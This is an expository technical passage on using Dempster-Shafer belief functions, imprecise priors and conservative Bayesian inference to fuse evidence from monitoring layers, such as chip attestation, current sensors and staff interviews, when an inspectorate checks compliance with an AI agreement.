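Belief in violation is 0.29 both when the sensor alone has r = 0.9 and when every layer has r = 0.5, but the plausibilities differ. In the first case the evidence mostly favours compliance, which has a belief of 0.67. In the second, 0.30 of the mass is on the whole frame and neither hypothesis has a belief above one half. The belief-function result has the advantage of showing this difference, which a single probability of violation would not.

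The table also shows that the result is sensitive to r. Reducing the sensor's reliability by a tenth cuts belief in violation by more than half, because it raises the mass that the alarm leaves on the whole frame from 0.025 to 0.1225. An inspectorate that chose 0.9 as a modest allowance for error would go from suspecting a violation to presuming compliance. It therefore needs to justify both the number and its decision to apply it to one layer and not another.

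Discounting a silence can be justified as doubt about the layer's detection rate, because the two give the same result. Suppose that attestation works with probability 0.5, and that when it doesn't work, it alarms at a rate of 0.01 for violators and everyone else. Its overall detection rate is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455. A silence from a layer with that detection rate puts 0.45 on compliance, the same as multiplying 0.899 by 0.5.

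Discounting an alarm is different. The same doubt about the sensor would lower its detection rate d from 0.8 to 0.41, but the mass on violation after an alarm would still be 0.95. Discounting the alarm by half would instead lower the mass on violation to 0.49. To get 0.49 by changing the error rates, with d still at 0.8, the inspectorate would have to raise the false-alarm rate from 0.02 to 0.41. But it can measure the false-alarm rate, unlike d. If clean sessions support 0.02, ignorance about d is no reason to discount the alarm by half.

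Doubts about f could still justify some discount. Kimpson's power monitor often flagged declared work when its reference recording was short and came from a single day. An inspectorate with a reference that poor should distrust the monitor's alarms because of this known weakness, not because no violator has ever tested the monitor.

### Haenni and Hartmann's models of partial knowledge

A single r does not show which of a layer's error rates is unknown. A more general approach derives the masses from whatever the user knows about a source. Haenni and Hartmann (2005) did this for two hypotheses and independent sources in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*. They wrote each model as a set of logical rules for when the source gives a positive report, and left out any rule the user does not know. They stress that a model represents our knowledge of the source, not its true behaviour.

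Their taxonomy has 21 models. Some are very simple, such as the "yes-man", which always gives a positive report, and the "naysayer", which never does. Kimpson's monitor with the faulty reference was close to a naysayer. Four other models are particularly relevant to an inspectorate:

| What the user knows about the layer | Masses after an alarm | Masses after a silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 on the whole frame | 1 on the whole frame |
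| It is right with probability r; otherwise nothing is known | r on violation, 1 − r on the whole frame | r on compliance, 1 − r on the whole frame |
| It knows the truth, and tells it with probability t | t on violation, 1 − t on compliance | t on compliance, 1 − t on violation |
| Its false-alarm rate is f; its detection rate is unknown | 1 − f on violation, f on the whole frame | f on violation, 1 − f on the whole frame |

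The second row is Shafer's discounting, applied to a source that reports without uncertainty. It also describes the first analysis of Betty and the fallen limb, where a 0.9 chance that she is reliable gave a belief of 0.9. A related model also assumes that an unreliable source reports at random, at a known rate. If an unreliable Betty would report a fallen limb half the time, her report rules out the cases in which she is unreliable and would have denied that a limb fell. Those cases had probability 0.05, so belief rises to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. Knowing how a source behaves when it is unreliable can therefore strengthen its evidence, even if it is no more likely to be reliable.

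The last row is the closest match to an untested layer, and its results are strange. In the running case, it gives violation a belief of 0.98 and a plausibility of 1. The two silences don't support compliance at all. They even slightly increase the support for violation, because a compliant party would sometimes have set off a false alarm, whereas a violator who can always evade the layer would never set off an alarm. If all three layers were silent, belief in violation would be 0.13 and belief in compliance would still be zero.

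The arithmetic is correct. When nothing is known about d, the analysis of each report has to allow for the detection rate that makes violation most plausible, which is 1 for an alarm and 0 for a silence. But no inspectorate could defend a method in which suspicion grows with every layer that finds nothing. The model is more useful as a warning that silence cannot support compliance without some knowledge of d. Any belief in compliance that an inspectorate draws from untested layers comes from its assumptions about their detection rates.

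Adding a prior changes these numbers but does not fix the model. With a 1% prior, the last row gives a 36% probability of violation, compared with 2.2% under the assumed detection rates. Haenni and Hartmann also let the user discount the prior by assigning it a degree of confidence. In their example, a coin is drawn from a bag of two fair coins and one unknown coin, so the user would assign even odds a confidence of two-thirds. This discount can also have a surprisingly large effect. If the inspectorate has only 0.5 confidence in its 1% prior, belief in violation in the undiscounted three-layer case rises from 0.022 to 0.53.

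Haenni and Hartmann regard all of the models as legitimate and leave the choice to the user, who has to know the application.

### Irrelevant layers and lying layers

A layer can fail by providing no information or by providing false information, and Shafer's discounting covers only the first. Pichon, Dubois and Denœux (2012) separated the two in *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion*. An irrelevant source provides no information about the question. A relevant source has information and either reports it truthfully or reports the opposite. Reporting the opposite is called "lying", but the term implies no intent, so it also covers a sensor with a systematic bias.

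If a relevant and truthful source reports a set A, we keep A. If the source is relevant but untruthful, we replace A with its complement, and if it is irrelevant, we replace A with the whole frame. Suppose the sensor has a 0.8 chance of being relevant and, when relevant, a 0.9 chance of being truthful. The masses after its alarm are:

- violation: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.975 = 0.702
- compliance: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.975 = 0.078
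- whole frame: the remaining 0.220

If the source is certainly truthful, this reduces to Shafer's discounting.

Few monitoring layers would lie in this full sense, because a lying layer would stay silent during violations and raise alarms when there were none. A violator who steals a chip's signing keys wants the records to always match the declaration, and one who coaches the staff wants interviews to turn up nothing. Both layers would be silent whether or not there was a violation, which makes them irrelevant. A wiring error that reversed a signal would produce real lying, but the many false alarms in clean sessions would reveal it immediately.

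Pichon's lecture includes a refinement that fits tampering better, in which a source may be untruthful only when it rules out a particular hypothesis. If coached staff are untruthful only when they rule out violation, their silence should leave both hypotheses open, but a confession should keep its full weight.

The model can also represent layers that fail together. The user assigns a probability to each combination of working and failing layers, so two layers need four probabilities that sum to one. If attestation and the interviews each have r = 0.5 and fail independently, both fail a quarter of the time. If a violator skilled enough to defeat one always defeats the other too, both fail half the time. If the sensor also has r = 0.5, this dependence raises belief in violation from 0.29 to 0.33 and its plausibility from 0.59 to 0.69. This detail is useful only if the inspectorate has some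 basis for the joint probabilities, but it has even less evidence about shared failures than about single ones.

### Discounting that depends on the hypothesis

Mercier, Quost and Denœux let a source's reliability depend on which hypothesis is true. They call this contextual discounting and compare the source to a physician, who may diagnose some diseases better than others. For each hypothesis, the user gives one reliability, which is how far to trust the source if that hypothesis is true.

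With two hypotheses, contextual discounting multiplies the mass on compliance by the layer's reliability under violation, and the mass on violation by its reliability under compliance. Reliability under violation applies to the mass on compliance because a report of compliance can be wrong only if there is a violation. If both reliabilities are equal, the result is the same as with Shafer's discounting. This equivalence no longer holds with three or more hypotheses, because contextual discounting can then move mass to intermediate sets as well as to the whole frame.

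This suits an untested layer well. Clean sessions show how the layer behaves under compliance, so an inspectorate with good records can set its reliability under compliance near 1, which barely discounts the alarm. The inspectorate is less sure how the layer behaves under violation, but that doubt weakens only the evidence from layers that raised no alarm. If attestation and the interviews have a reliability of 0.5 under violation, belief in violation is 0.94 and its plausibility is 0.97. Adding the 1% prior as a further source gives a 15% probability of violation.

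The 0.5 is still a guess, but an error in it now matters less. As the reliability of the two silent layers under violation falls from 1 to 0, belief in violation rises from 0.69 to 0.975. With the 1% prior, the probability of violation rises from 2.2% to 29%. That range is wide, but the alarm still counts throughout it, whereas an arbitrary discount on the sensor would make the alarm disappear.

Users rarely know a source in such detail. Pichon, Mercier and colleagues (2015), in *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms*, give the easy case of a mercury thermometer, which engineers know in advance is useless outside about −38 to 356°C. For less obvious cases, they found two existing methods for estimating contextual reliability and extended one of them. Both methods learn from cases where the truth is known.

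### Learning r from labelled cases

The same kind of data can supply Shafer's single r. Elouedi, Mellouli and Smets (2004) proposed running a sensor on objects whose true class is known and choosing the discount that brings its reports closest to the truth. To measure closeness, they convert each discounted mass function into pignistic probabilities, which split the mass on a set equally among its members, and calculate the distance between these probabilities and the correct answers.

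Pichon illustrates the method with four aircraft, each an aeroplane, a glider or a helicopter. For one aeroplane, the classifier puts half its mass on helicopter and none on aeroplane alone. For the others it is partly right or undecided. The discount that best fits all four cases removes about two-thirds of the mass, so r is about one-third. Nobody has to judge the classifier's reliability, and anyone with the same four cases can check the result.

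An untested layer has no labelled violations, and using the method without them can be worse than not using it. Suppose an inspectorate fits r to 300 clean sessions in which attestation was always silent. Every silence was correct, so the best fit is r = 1, but a disconnected device would get the same score. Kimpson's blind monitor would get a reliability at least as high as the working one's.

Staged violations could provide the missing labels, but the fitted r would then be an average over the testers' methods of evasion, so it would have the same weakness as a detection rate averaged over those methods.

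### Inferring r from disagreement

Other methods need no labelled cases. They compare the sources with one another and discount those that disagree with the rest. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, recommends this when reliability cannot be learned from a database. Klein and Colot, in *Automatic discounting rate computation using a dissent criterion*, state that it requires assuming "the majority opinion is the actual one".

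Klein and Colot average all the mass functions and measure each source's distance from the average. They discard a share of the source's mass equal to that distance, which lies between 0 and 1. They repeat the process on the discounted masses, then choose the round whose combined result comes closest to certainty about one answer.

To test this on the running case, suppose the sensor is right and the other two layers are blind to this violation. The correct treatment is to give the blind layers r = 0, which leaves a belief of 0.975 in violation. The first round of Klein and Colot's method instead produces these values:

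| Layer | Distance from the average | Resulting r | Correct r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation (silent) | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Current sensor (alarm) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Staff interviews (silent) | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0 |

Belief in violation falls to 0.18. The only layer that detected the violation receives the lowest reliability. The interviews receive the highest reliability, largely because their weak report happens to be close to the average.

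Martin's approach fails the same test. It converts a source's conflict with the others, c, into a reliability of (1 − c^λ)^(1/λ). The user chooses λ, a positive number, and nothing in the inspection indicates which value to use. If we measure conflict by the average distance between mass functions, the sensor's conflict is 0.85. Martin plots the formula for λ = 2 and λ = 1/2. With λ = 2, the sensor's reliability is 0.53 and belief in violation is 0.17, while with λ = 1/2 both are 0.006.

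A third method, by Schubert, measures how much conflict each source causes. Removing the sensor from the running case would reduce K from 0.92 to zero, so this method would also attribute most of the conflict to the sensor.

These methods are reasonable when many similar instruments measure the same thing and only a few are faulty. Klein and Colot simulated 100 sources, of which a growing number backed the wrong answer, and greatly reduced the conflict while the faulty sources were a small minority. But once more than half the sources back the wrong answer, Klein and Colot call those sources the reliable ones, because they carry the majority opinion. Under an AI agreement, a capable violator would try to silence as many layers as possible, and the more layers it silenced, the less reliable any remaining alarm would seem.

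When only one sensor raises an alarm, discounting that sensor because the other layers are silent counts their silence twice, since Dempster's rule already weighs it against the alarm. Most alarms are false when violations are rare, but the prior and the false-alarm rate already account for that.

### Choosing an assumption about the sources

Another approach is to treat reliability as unknown and compare several assumptions about it. In *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*, Pichon, Destercke and Burger start by assuming that every source is reliable. They combine the reports without rescaling and measure consistency by the plausibility of the most plausible hypothesis. If consistency is below a chosen threshold, for which they suggest 0.8, they try a weaker assumption, for example that all but one of the sources are reliable, without specifying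 which one is unreliable. They stop at the first assumption that reaches the threshold. Weaker assumptions never reduce consistency, but they give less precise answers, so stopping early keeps as much information as possible.

Pichon and colleagues applied the method to a nuclear-safety exercise in which ten participants had estimated a peak temperature in a reactor test. There was no dependable way to know how reliable each participant was. The estimates had a consistency of 0.19 if all ten participants were assumed reliable, 0.81 if nine were, and 1 if eight were. Under the last assumption, two neighbouring temperature bands out of six stood out as the most plausible. They value the method partly because it is easy to explain to someone outside the field that the estimates agree fully if we assume that eight of the ten sources are reliable.

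In the three-layer case, assuming that every layer is reliable gives a consistency of 0.056. Assuming that two of the three are reliable raises it to 1, so the method stops there. Compliance then has a belief of 0.40 and a plausibility of 1, while violation has a belief of zero and a plausibility of 0.60. This leaves violation more plausible than discounting the sensor would. But under the two-of-three assumption, a lone alarm can never produce belief in violation, however low the sensor's false-alarm rate, because no second layer supports it.

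The user can also lower the reliability of individual sources step by step, some faster than others. If the inspectorate doubts only the sensor, it reaches the 0.8 threshold at r = 0.21, and belief in violation is 0.01. If it doubts only the two silent layers, it reaches the same threshold at r = 0.16 for each, and belief in violation is 0.97. Both results are equally consistent, so the inspectorate can choose between them only by using what it knows about the layers. It has measured false alarms but not missed violations, which favours doubting the silent layers.

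### Counting the same doubt twice

Even a well-founded discount can do harm if an analyst applies it more than once. Successive discounts multiply, so two discounts with r = 0.5 have the same effect as one with r = 0.25. If the analyst discounted all three layers in the running case twice in this way, belief in violation would fall from 0.29 to 0.18 and its plausibility would rise from 0.59 to 0.75, so the inspectorate would appear to know much less than it did.

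This mistake is easy to make because the same doubt can enter at several stages. Engineers worried about forged chip records might lower attestation's detection rate from 0.9 to 0.455 before calculating any masses. Silence from that layer would then put a mass of 0.45 on compliance. An analyst with the same worry might apply r = 0.5 to that mass, reducing it to 0.22. Each step is reasonable alone, but together they count the possibility of forged records twice and remove three-quarters of the layer's original mass.

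Applying two discounts is legitimate if they represent independent ways of failing. For example, a current probe may be badly calibrated, and the owner may also have found a way to route power around it. If the probe has a 0.9 chance of avoiding the first problem and a 0.8 chance of avoiding the second, its overall reliability is 0.72. To distinguish such cases from double counting, the inspectorate should record the reason for each discount and the stage at which it was applied.

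The record also lets the analyst undo a discount that was mistaken or is no longer justified, using an operation called de-discounting that Thierry Denœux and Smets introduced. The analyst divides the mass of each set smaller than the whole frame by the old r. If the sensor's alarm has a mass of 0.244 on violation after two discounts of one half, dividing by 0.5 restores the 0.4875 that it had after one. The inspectorate could do the same after new trials had settled an old doubt, provided it still knew which r it had applied.

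## Expressing unknown reliability with Bayesian priors and intervals

Like the Los Alamos guide, the computer scientist Fabio Cuzzolin claims that Bayesian methods cannot represent ignorance. He writes that Bayesian reasoning "just cannot model" it. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), a position paper, makes the milder claim that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance. The paper concedes that placing priors over priors might solve part of the problem, but objects that this takes a great deal of computing in large models.

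That objection hardly matters to an inspectorate with a handful of layers, because its calculations need only school algebra and an occasional integral. In *A Bayesian approach to fusing uncertain, imprecise and conflicting information*, Maskell (2008) answers the main objection by agreeing that a simple Bayesian model handles imprecise information badly, but recommending a larger model that keeps the rules of probability. An analyst who doubts a probability in the model can treat it as another unknown, which for an untested layer is the detection rate d. The analyst can average over a prior on d, let d range over an interval, or calculate the worst case allowed by a few justified statements about d.

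### Averaging over a prior on d

If d is uncertain, the probability that a violator produces a silence is the average of 1 − d over the prior, which depends only on the mean of d. A flat prior makes every value from 0 to 1 equally probable and has a mean of 0.5. For a single report, it therefore gives the same result as certainty that the layer catches exactly half of all violators. The critics are right that, in this case, ignorance of d and precise knowledge of it can give the same result.

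A flat prior on d and a known d of 0.5 give different predictions once there is a second report. If a layer checks the same violator twice and d is known to be 0.5, the layer stays silent both times with probability 0.25. With a flat prior, the probability is the average of (1 − d)², which is 1/3. It is higher because the first silence suggests that d is low, which makes a second silence more likely.

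In the running case, separate flat priors on the three detection rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.505 for attestation's silence and 25 for the sensor's alarm. The ratio for the interviews stays at 0.556 because their assumed rate was already 0.5. A 1% prior probability of violation then becomes 6.6%, compared with 2.2% under the assumed rates. If the three layers shared one unknown detection rate d, the average of d(1 − d)² would be 1/12 and the probability of violation would be 4.5%.

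However, a flat prior is not neutral. Maskell points out that nobody can be ignorant about every description of a quantity at once. For example, a prior that is uniform over the x and y coordinates of points on a plane is not uniform over their distance and direction. Similarly, a prior that is flat for each monitoring layer is far from flat for the layers taken together.

### Six silent layers

Suppose six untested layers monitor a site and none raises an alarm. Their false-alarm rates are so close to zero that a compliant party would almost certainly produce this result. The likelihood ratio is then the probability that a violator would escape detection by all six. The inspectorate's prior probability of violation is 10%.

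| Assumption about d | Likelihood ratio of six silences | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|
| A separate flat prior for each layer | 1/64 | 0.17% |
| One flat prior on a rate that all six share | 1/7 | 1.6% |
| None | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 to 10% |

With separate priors, each silence halves the odds of violation, so six silences multiply the odds by 1/64. With a shared detection rate d, six silences multiply the odds by the average of (1 − d)⁶, which is 1/7. The first silence still halves the odds, but the second reduces them by only a third and the sixth by only a seventh, because each silence from a violator would also be evidence that the shared rate is low. It would take 63 silent layers with a shared rate to reach the 1/64 that six layers give with separate priors.

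An inspectorate that assumes nothing about d must allow for the possibility that no layer can detect anything. In that case the silences provide no evidence, so the upper limit stays at its initial 10%.

Separate flat priors imply a strong claim about the whole system, even though they give each layer only an even chance of catching a violator. With six layers, they imply a 98.4% chance that at least one would alarm for a violator. They also imply a 97% probability that the six layers together would catch more than nine in ten violators, compared with 68% under a shared flat prior. An inspectorate that chose separate flat priors because it knew nothing about any layer would therefore be almost certain, before receiving any reports, that its system worked.

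Whether the unknowns are separate or shared is a different question from the one about independence in the first analysis of the running case. Even if layers report independently once their detection rates are fixed, an analyst who is unsure of those rates may still have to treat the reports as related. Some unknowns are plausibly separate, since whether a violator can extract a chip's signing keys has little to do with whether a nervous engineer would confess. Others are shared, such as the violator's budget or how closely the violator has studied the monitoring system.

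Even a small chance that all layers fail together can dominate the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a violator could defeat every layer, and that otherwise each layer has its own flat prior. The likelihood ratio for six silent layers is then 0.1 + 0.9/64, or 0.114, and the probability of violation is 1.3%. This is seven times the probability under wholly separate priors, and adding more silent layers could not bring it below 1.1%.

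Belief functions behave in the same way. With f = 0 and an average detection rate of 0.5, each silence puts a mass of 0.5 on compliance and 0.5 on the whole frame. Combining six of them by Dempster's rule leaves 0.5⁶, or 1/64, on the whole frame and gives compliance a belief of 0.984. If the analyst then adds the 10% prior as a further source, the probability of violation is 0.17%, exactly the Bayesian figure. If instead a single fault has an even chance of disabling all six layers, belief in compliance is only 0.5, however many layers are silent.

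All these calculations use the same evidence, that no layer raised an alarm. In both frameworks, the high confidence comes from assuming that each layer's weaknesses are unrelated to those of the others. Analysts can easily make this assumption without noticing, because in either framework they make it by writing down one number per layer and multiplying.

Engineers who test safety-critical software make a similar assumption when they treat test results as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how much reliability assessments depend on this assumption. A program that fails on a fraction x of demands passes n independent tests with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. But failures may cluster, so that one failure makes the next more likely. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result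 of the one before, and the probability of passing them all is 1 − x for any n.

If a program fails 1% of demands, the probability of 1,000 successes in a row is about 1 in 23,000 when the tests are independent, and 99% when they are perfectly correlated. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic". In their method, the assessor states how probable it is that the results are correlated, then calculates the lowest confidence in the software consistent with that doubt. They do not recommend simply assuming perfect correlation. An inspectorate could express its doubts about shared weaknesses in the same way.

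### Letting d range over an interval

Averaging over a prior on d produces a single number, even when the prior was chosen mostly by convention. Robust Bayesian analysis instead repeats the calculation for every prior in a set and reports the lowest and highest results. The statistician Peter Walley went further in a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, using sets of probability distributions to represent beliefs.

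In the running case, suppose that each layer's detection rate could be anywhere from its false-alarm rate to 1. The posterior probability of violation is highest if the sensor detects every violator and the two silent layers alarm no more often for violators than for anyone else. The sensor's alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02 = 50, both silences have a ratio of 1, and a 1% prior becomes 34%. The posterior is lowest if attestation detects every violator, because its silence then rules out a violation. The posterior could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 34%.

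The lower limit on d prevents what statisticians call dilation, in which the inspectorate can be sure before the sensor reports that the report will leave it less certain. For the sensor alone, with a 1% prior, letting d range from 0 to 1 gives a probability range of 0 to 34% after an alarm and 0 to 1.02% after silence. Both ranges extend below and above the original 1%.

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, explain how dilation arises in a well-known puzzle. A warden has chosen one of three prisoners at random for parole, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. A's chance of parole was 1/3 before the answer and is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the guard chooses a name when both B and C will be executed. The range would be the same if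 the guard had named C. But a guard who favours naming B in that situation cannot also favour naming C, so the upper limits for the two answers rely on incompatible assumptions.

The sensor's two upper limits are incompatible in the same way, since one requires d = 1 and the other d = 0. Requiring d to be at least f removes the dilation. An alarm then gives 1% to 34%, so it can never count in a party's favour, and a silence gives 0% to 1%, so it can never count against the party.

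The requirement is reasonable for most layers but may not hold, because a violator who disabled a layer completely would also suppress its false alarms, making d zero. Allowing for this in the running case raises the upper end of the range only from 34% to 36%.

Better information about d narrows the range, as these illustrative limits show:

| Limits on the detection rates | Probability of violation |
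|---|---|
| Each d from f to 1 | 0 to 34% |
| Attestation at least 0.7, others from f to 1 | 0 to 13% |
| Attestation 0.7 to 0.95, sensor at least 0.4, interviews 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2% to 13% |

The upper end of the interval falls when the inspectorate can show that a silent layer would catch a good share of violators, and the lower end rises above zero only when the inspectorate can show that both silent layers would miss some. A successful staged evasion is useful here too, because it rules out the claim that silence proves compliance.

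### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior contains many details that nobody can justify, while a bare interval ignores any evidence an inspectorate has about which values of d are more probable. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise developed in research on software reliability for systems such as those that shut down nuclear reactors. Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and Strigini, Zhao and others have extended it. The assessor fixes only the prior statements that evidence supports. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a program fails at most one demand in 1,000 because its developers had to meet a strict safety standard. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

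Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, set out a general form of the method. They show that when the assessor states the probability that the failure rate lies in each of several ranges, the worst prior puts all the probability of each range on a single point, so the problem reduces to finding one point per range. This prior treats most failure rates as impossible, but they explain that the assessor believes only the original statements, and that the prior is the most pessimistic one consistent with them.

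One of Salako and Muhammad's examples shows how much a convenient prior can affect a result. An assessor wants a 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a flat prior on the failure rate, 4,602 consecutive successes are enough. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with those three probabilities requires 46,861 successes. The flat prior's shape within those ranges therefore reduced the required testing by about nine-tenths. If the program fails once, the requirement rises to 9,229 demands with the flat prior and 52,320 with the worst one.

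If the assessor can state only the probability that the failure rate lies below a given limit, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, no matter how many successes accompany it. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, arguing that the zero corresponds to an unfavourable possibility that the assessor's evidence is too weak to exclude. Their defence is fair, provided that nobody mistakes the worst case for a best estimate.

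An inspectorate could apply the method to detection rates. Suppose trials and engineering analysis justify 80% confidence that d is at least 0.7 for each of the six silent layers. The worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 0.7 and the other 20% at zero, so a violator escapes any one layer with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. If the layers' values of d are independent, the likelihood ratio for six silences is 0.44⁶, or about 0.007, and a 10% prior probability of a violation falls to 0.08%.

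But the inspectorate also needs evidence that the layers' unknown detection rates are independent. Without it, the worst case is a 20% probability that all six layers have a detection rate of zero. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 × 0.3⁶ + 0.2, or about 0.20, and the probability of violation is 2.2%. That is 27 times the previous figure, although the evidence about each layer is the same. An inspectorate that wanted a stronger conclusion would gain more from investigating how its layers might fail together than from adding a seventh.

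In the running case, if the inspectorate could justify the same 80% statement about attestation, and could say nothing more about the other two layers, the upper limit on the probability of violation would fall from 34% to 18%.

The worst-case prior depends on the claim. An inspectorate that wants to certify compliance should assume that the sensor catches every violator, because this gives the sensor's alarm the most weight. Before accusing the party of a violation, it should consider the possibility that attestation catches every violator, so that its silence clears the party. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about software when they call conservatism "relative, not absolute". An inspectorate therefore has to say which error it is guarding against before it calls an estimate conservative.

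The worst case gets closer to the ordinary Bayesian answer as an assessor justifies more statements, and Salako and Muhammad show that the two converge as those statements approach a complete prior. An inspectorate can therefore start from a wide interval and add statements about d as its trials support them.

### When more reports do not narrow the interval

An analyst with a single prior can usually expect more data to reduce uncertainty, but this may not happen with a set of priors. If the inspectorate assumes nothing about d, six silent layers leave the probability of violation between 0 and 10%. Neither 600 silent layers nor years of clean sessions would narrow that range, because the set would still include the possibility that every layer is blind.

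Philosophers call this belief inertia. It affects the prior probability of violation as well as d. If an inspectorate lets that prior take any value between 0 and 1, no alarm, however strong, can narrow the range, because a sufficiently extreme prior can outweigh it. Limiting the prior to between 0.1% and 10% solves much of the problem. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 40 then moves the range to between 4% and 82%. However, the odds at the upper limit are 111 times those at the lower limit both before and after the alarm, so the alarm resolves none of the disagreement about the prior.

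Walley proved more generally that if beliefs start out as vague as possible, they stay that way regardless of the data. He therefore proposed "near-ignorance", which uses a slightly less vague set of priors. This set still gives the next outcome a probability of anywhere from 0 to 1, but it allows learning. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) describes both Walley's result and his proposal.

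Staged violations fit this remedy well. For a set of priors that Walley proposed, k alarms in n staged violations put the expected value of d between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s)

where s is a number that the analyst chooses to control how quickly the range narrows. With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before any trials, and 0.96 to 1 after 48 alarms in 48 trials. It applies only to violations like the staged ones, but it does narrow.

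Piatti and colleagues show that this success depends on the analyst observing each outcome with no possibility of error. In their example, an analyst uses a medical test with known error rates to learn how common a disease is. If the analyst starts from near-ignorance, no number of results will teach them anything, even if the error rates are tiny. The same would be true of the staged violations if there were a one-in-a-million chance of recording an alarm as a silence or a silence as an alarm. This happens because the set includes priors so extreme that it is always more reasonable to attribute the results to recording errors than to revise the initial belief. Piatti and colleagues conclude that analysts need initial beliefs stronger than near-ignorance. This seems right for an inspectorate, which should not let a negligible risk of clerical error prevent it from learning from its trials.

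Choosing a stronger starting point reintroduces judgement, which the use of sets was partly meant to avoid. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, makes this point against philosophers who say that a set should contain every probability function compatible with the evidence. Vallinder argues that such a set would make almost all of our beliefs inert, and that we can avoid this only by letting people choose a narrower set to start from, in which case sets lose much of their advantage over a single subjective prior. However, Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of sets, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to solve the problem with constraints on the set as a whole.

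Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, calls inertia "a devastating objection" to sets of probabilities and argues that belief functions avoid it. Smith uses Roger White's example of a test tube that contains one of two chemicals, X or Y. Nobody knows how common either is, and a test that is right 90% of the time indicates X. If the prior for X can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the posterior, and this is the inertia. The belief-function analysis starts with all the mass on the whole frame, and the test moves 0.9 of it to X, which matches the 90% that Smith and White both consider the obvious answer.

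But the answer depends on the base rate, as it did for Betty's report of a fallen limb. If only one tube in 100 contains X, then after a positive result there is just an 8% chance that the tube contains X. White's example gives no base rate, and a wide interval correctly reflects that.

The example also gives the test a known accuracy, which an untested layer lacks. If the inspectorate knows nothing about how a layer's reports relate to the truth, each report is vacuous, so belief functions, like intervals, do not change with the evidence until someone supplies a reliability.

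Whether a wide interval is a failure depends partly on what it is for. Gong and Meng note that a wide interval is troubling if we read it as an estimate of some true probability, since evidence ought to tighten an estimate. If the limits instead represent the prices at which someone would accept a bet, a wide interval means only that the person should decline to bet. An inspectorate cannot always decline to reach a finding, so it needs a separate rule for choosing an action when the interval is wide.

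For the running case, the range of 0 to 34% correctly reflects how little anyone knows about the three layers. The averaging method gave 6.6% from the same reports, which implies a 93% probability of compliance and would satisfy the 90% standard that Baker and colleagues mention. The interval puts the probability of compliance anywhere from 66% to 100%, so whether the party meets the standard depends on detection rates that nobody has measured. An inspectorate that published only the average would be presenting a result of its flat priors as a finding about the party.

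## When Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule give the same answer

In the running case, Bayes' rule with an even prior gives a 69% probability of violation, and Dempster's rule with no prior gives violation a belief of 0.69. The figures match because both rules do the same multiplication whenever the masses come from the layers' detection and false-alarm rates. The frameworks can still differ in whether to use a prior, how to treat a report that does not distinguish between two hypotheses, and how to turn masses into a probability.

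### Why plausibilities multiply

The plausibility of violation is the total mass on the sets that contain it. When Dempster's rule combines two sets, their intersection contains violation only if both sets do. The combined plausibility therefore comes from every pair in which both sets contain violation, and the products of their masses add up to the first source's plausibility times the second's. After rescaling, for any single hypothesis h,

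Pl₁₂(h) = Pl₁(h) × Pl₂(h) ÷ (1 − K)

The factor 1 − K is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we divide the plausibility of violation by that of compliance. The combined ratio is the product of the separate ratios, as in the odds form of Bayes' rule. Voorbraak proved the general result in 1989. In *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* (2003), Cobb and Shenoy made this result their main reason for using normalised plausibility, which rescales the plausibilities of single hypotheses to sum to one.

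### Matching the masses to the likelihoods

The two rules agree if each report's plausibility ratio equals its likelihood ratio. For an alarm from a layer with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the analyst puts a mass of 1 − f/d on violation and f/d on the whole frame. Violation then has plausibility 1 and compliance has plausibility f/d, which gives a ratio of d/f. For a silence, the analyst puts (d − f)/(1 − f) on compliance and the remaining (1 − d)/(1 − f) on the whole frame, which gives a ratio of (1 − d)/(1 − f). Both formulas require d ≥ f.

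These formulas produce the masses already used for the three layers:

| Layer and report | Mass | Plausibility of violation | Plausibility of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation, silence | 0.899 on compliance | 0.101 | 1 |
| Current sensor, alarm | 0.975 on violation | 1 | 0.025 |
| Staff interviews, silence | 0.444 on compliance | 0.556 | 1 |
| Product | | 0.0561 | 0.0250 |

Dividing the products by 1 − K = 0.0797 gives plausibilities of 0.704 for violation and 0.314 for compliance. The combined masses are 0.686 on violation, 0.296 on compliance and 0.018 on the whole frame. The normalised plausibility of violation is 0.704/(0.704 + 0.314) = 0.692, which is exactly what Bayes' rule gives from even prior odds.

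Engineers have used this match in practice. *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* (Peri, 2001) describes an aircraft identification system that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory was developing with US Navy funding. Its developers calculated plausibilities from likelihoods, then assigned the corresponding mass to each type of aircraft and the rest to the frame. Peri reports that this improved the system's performance.

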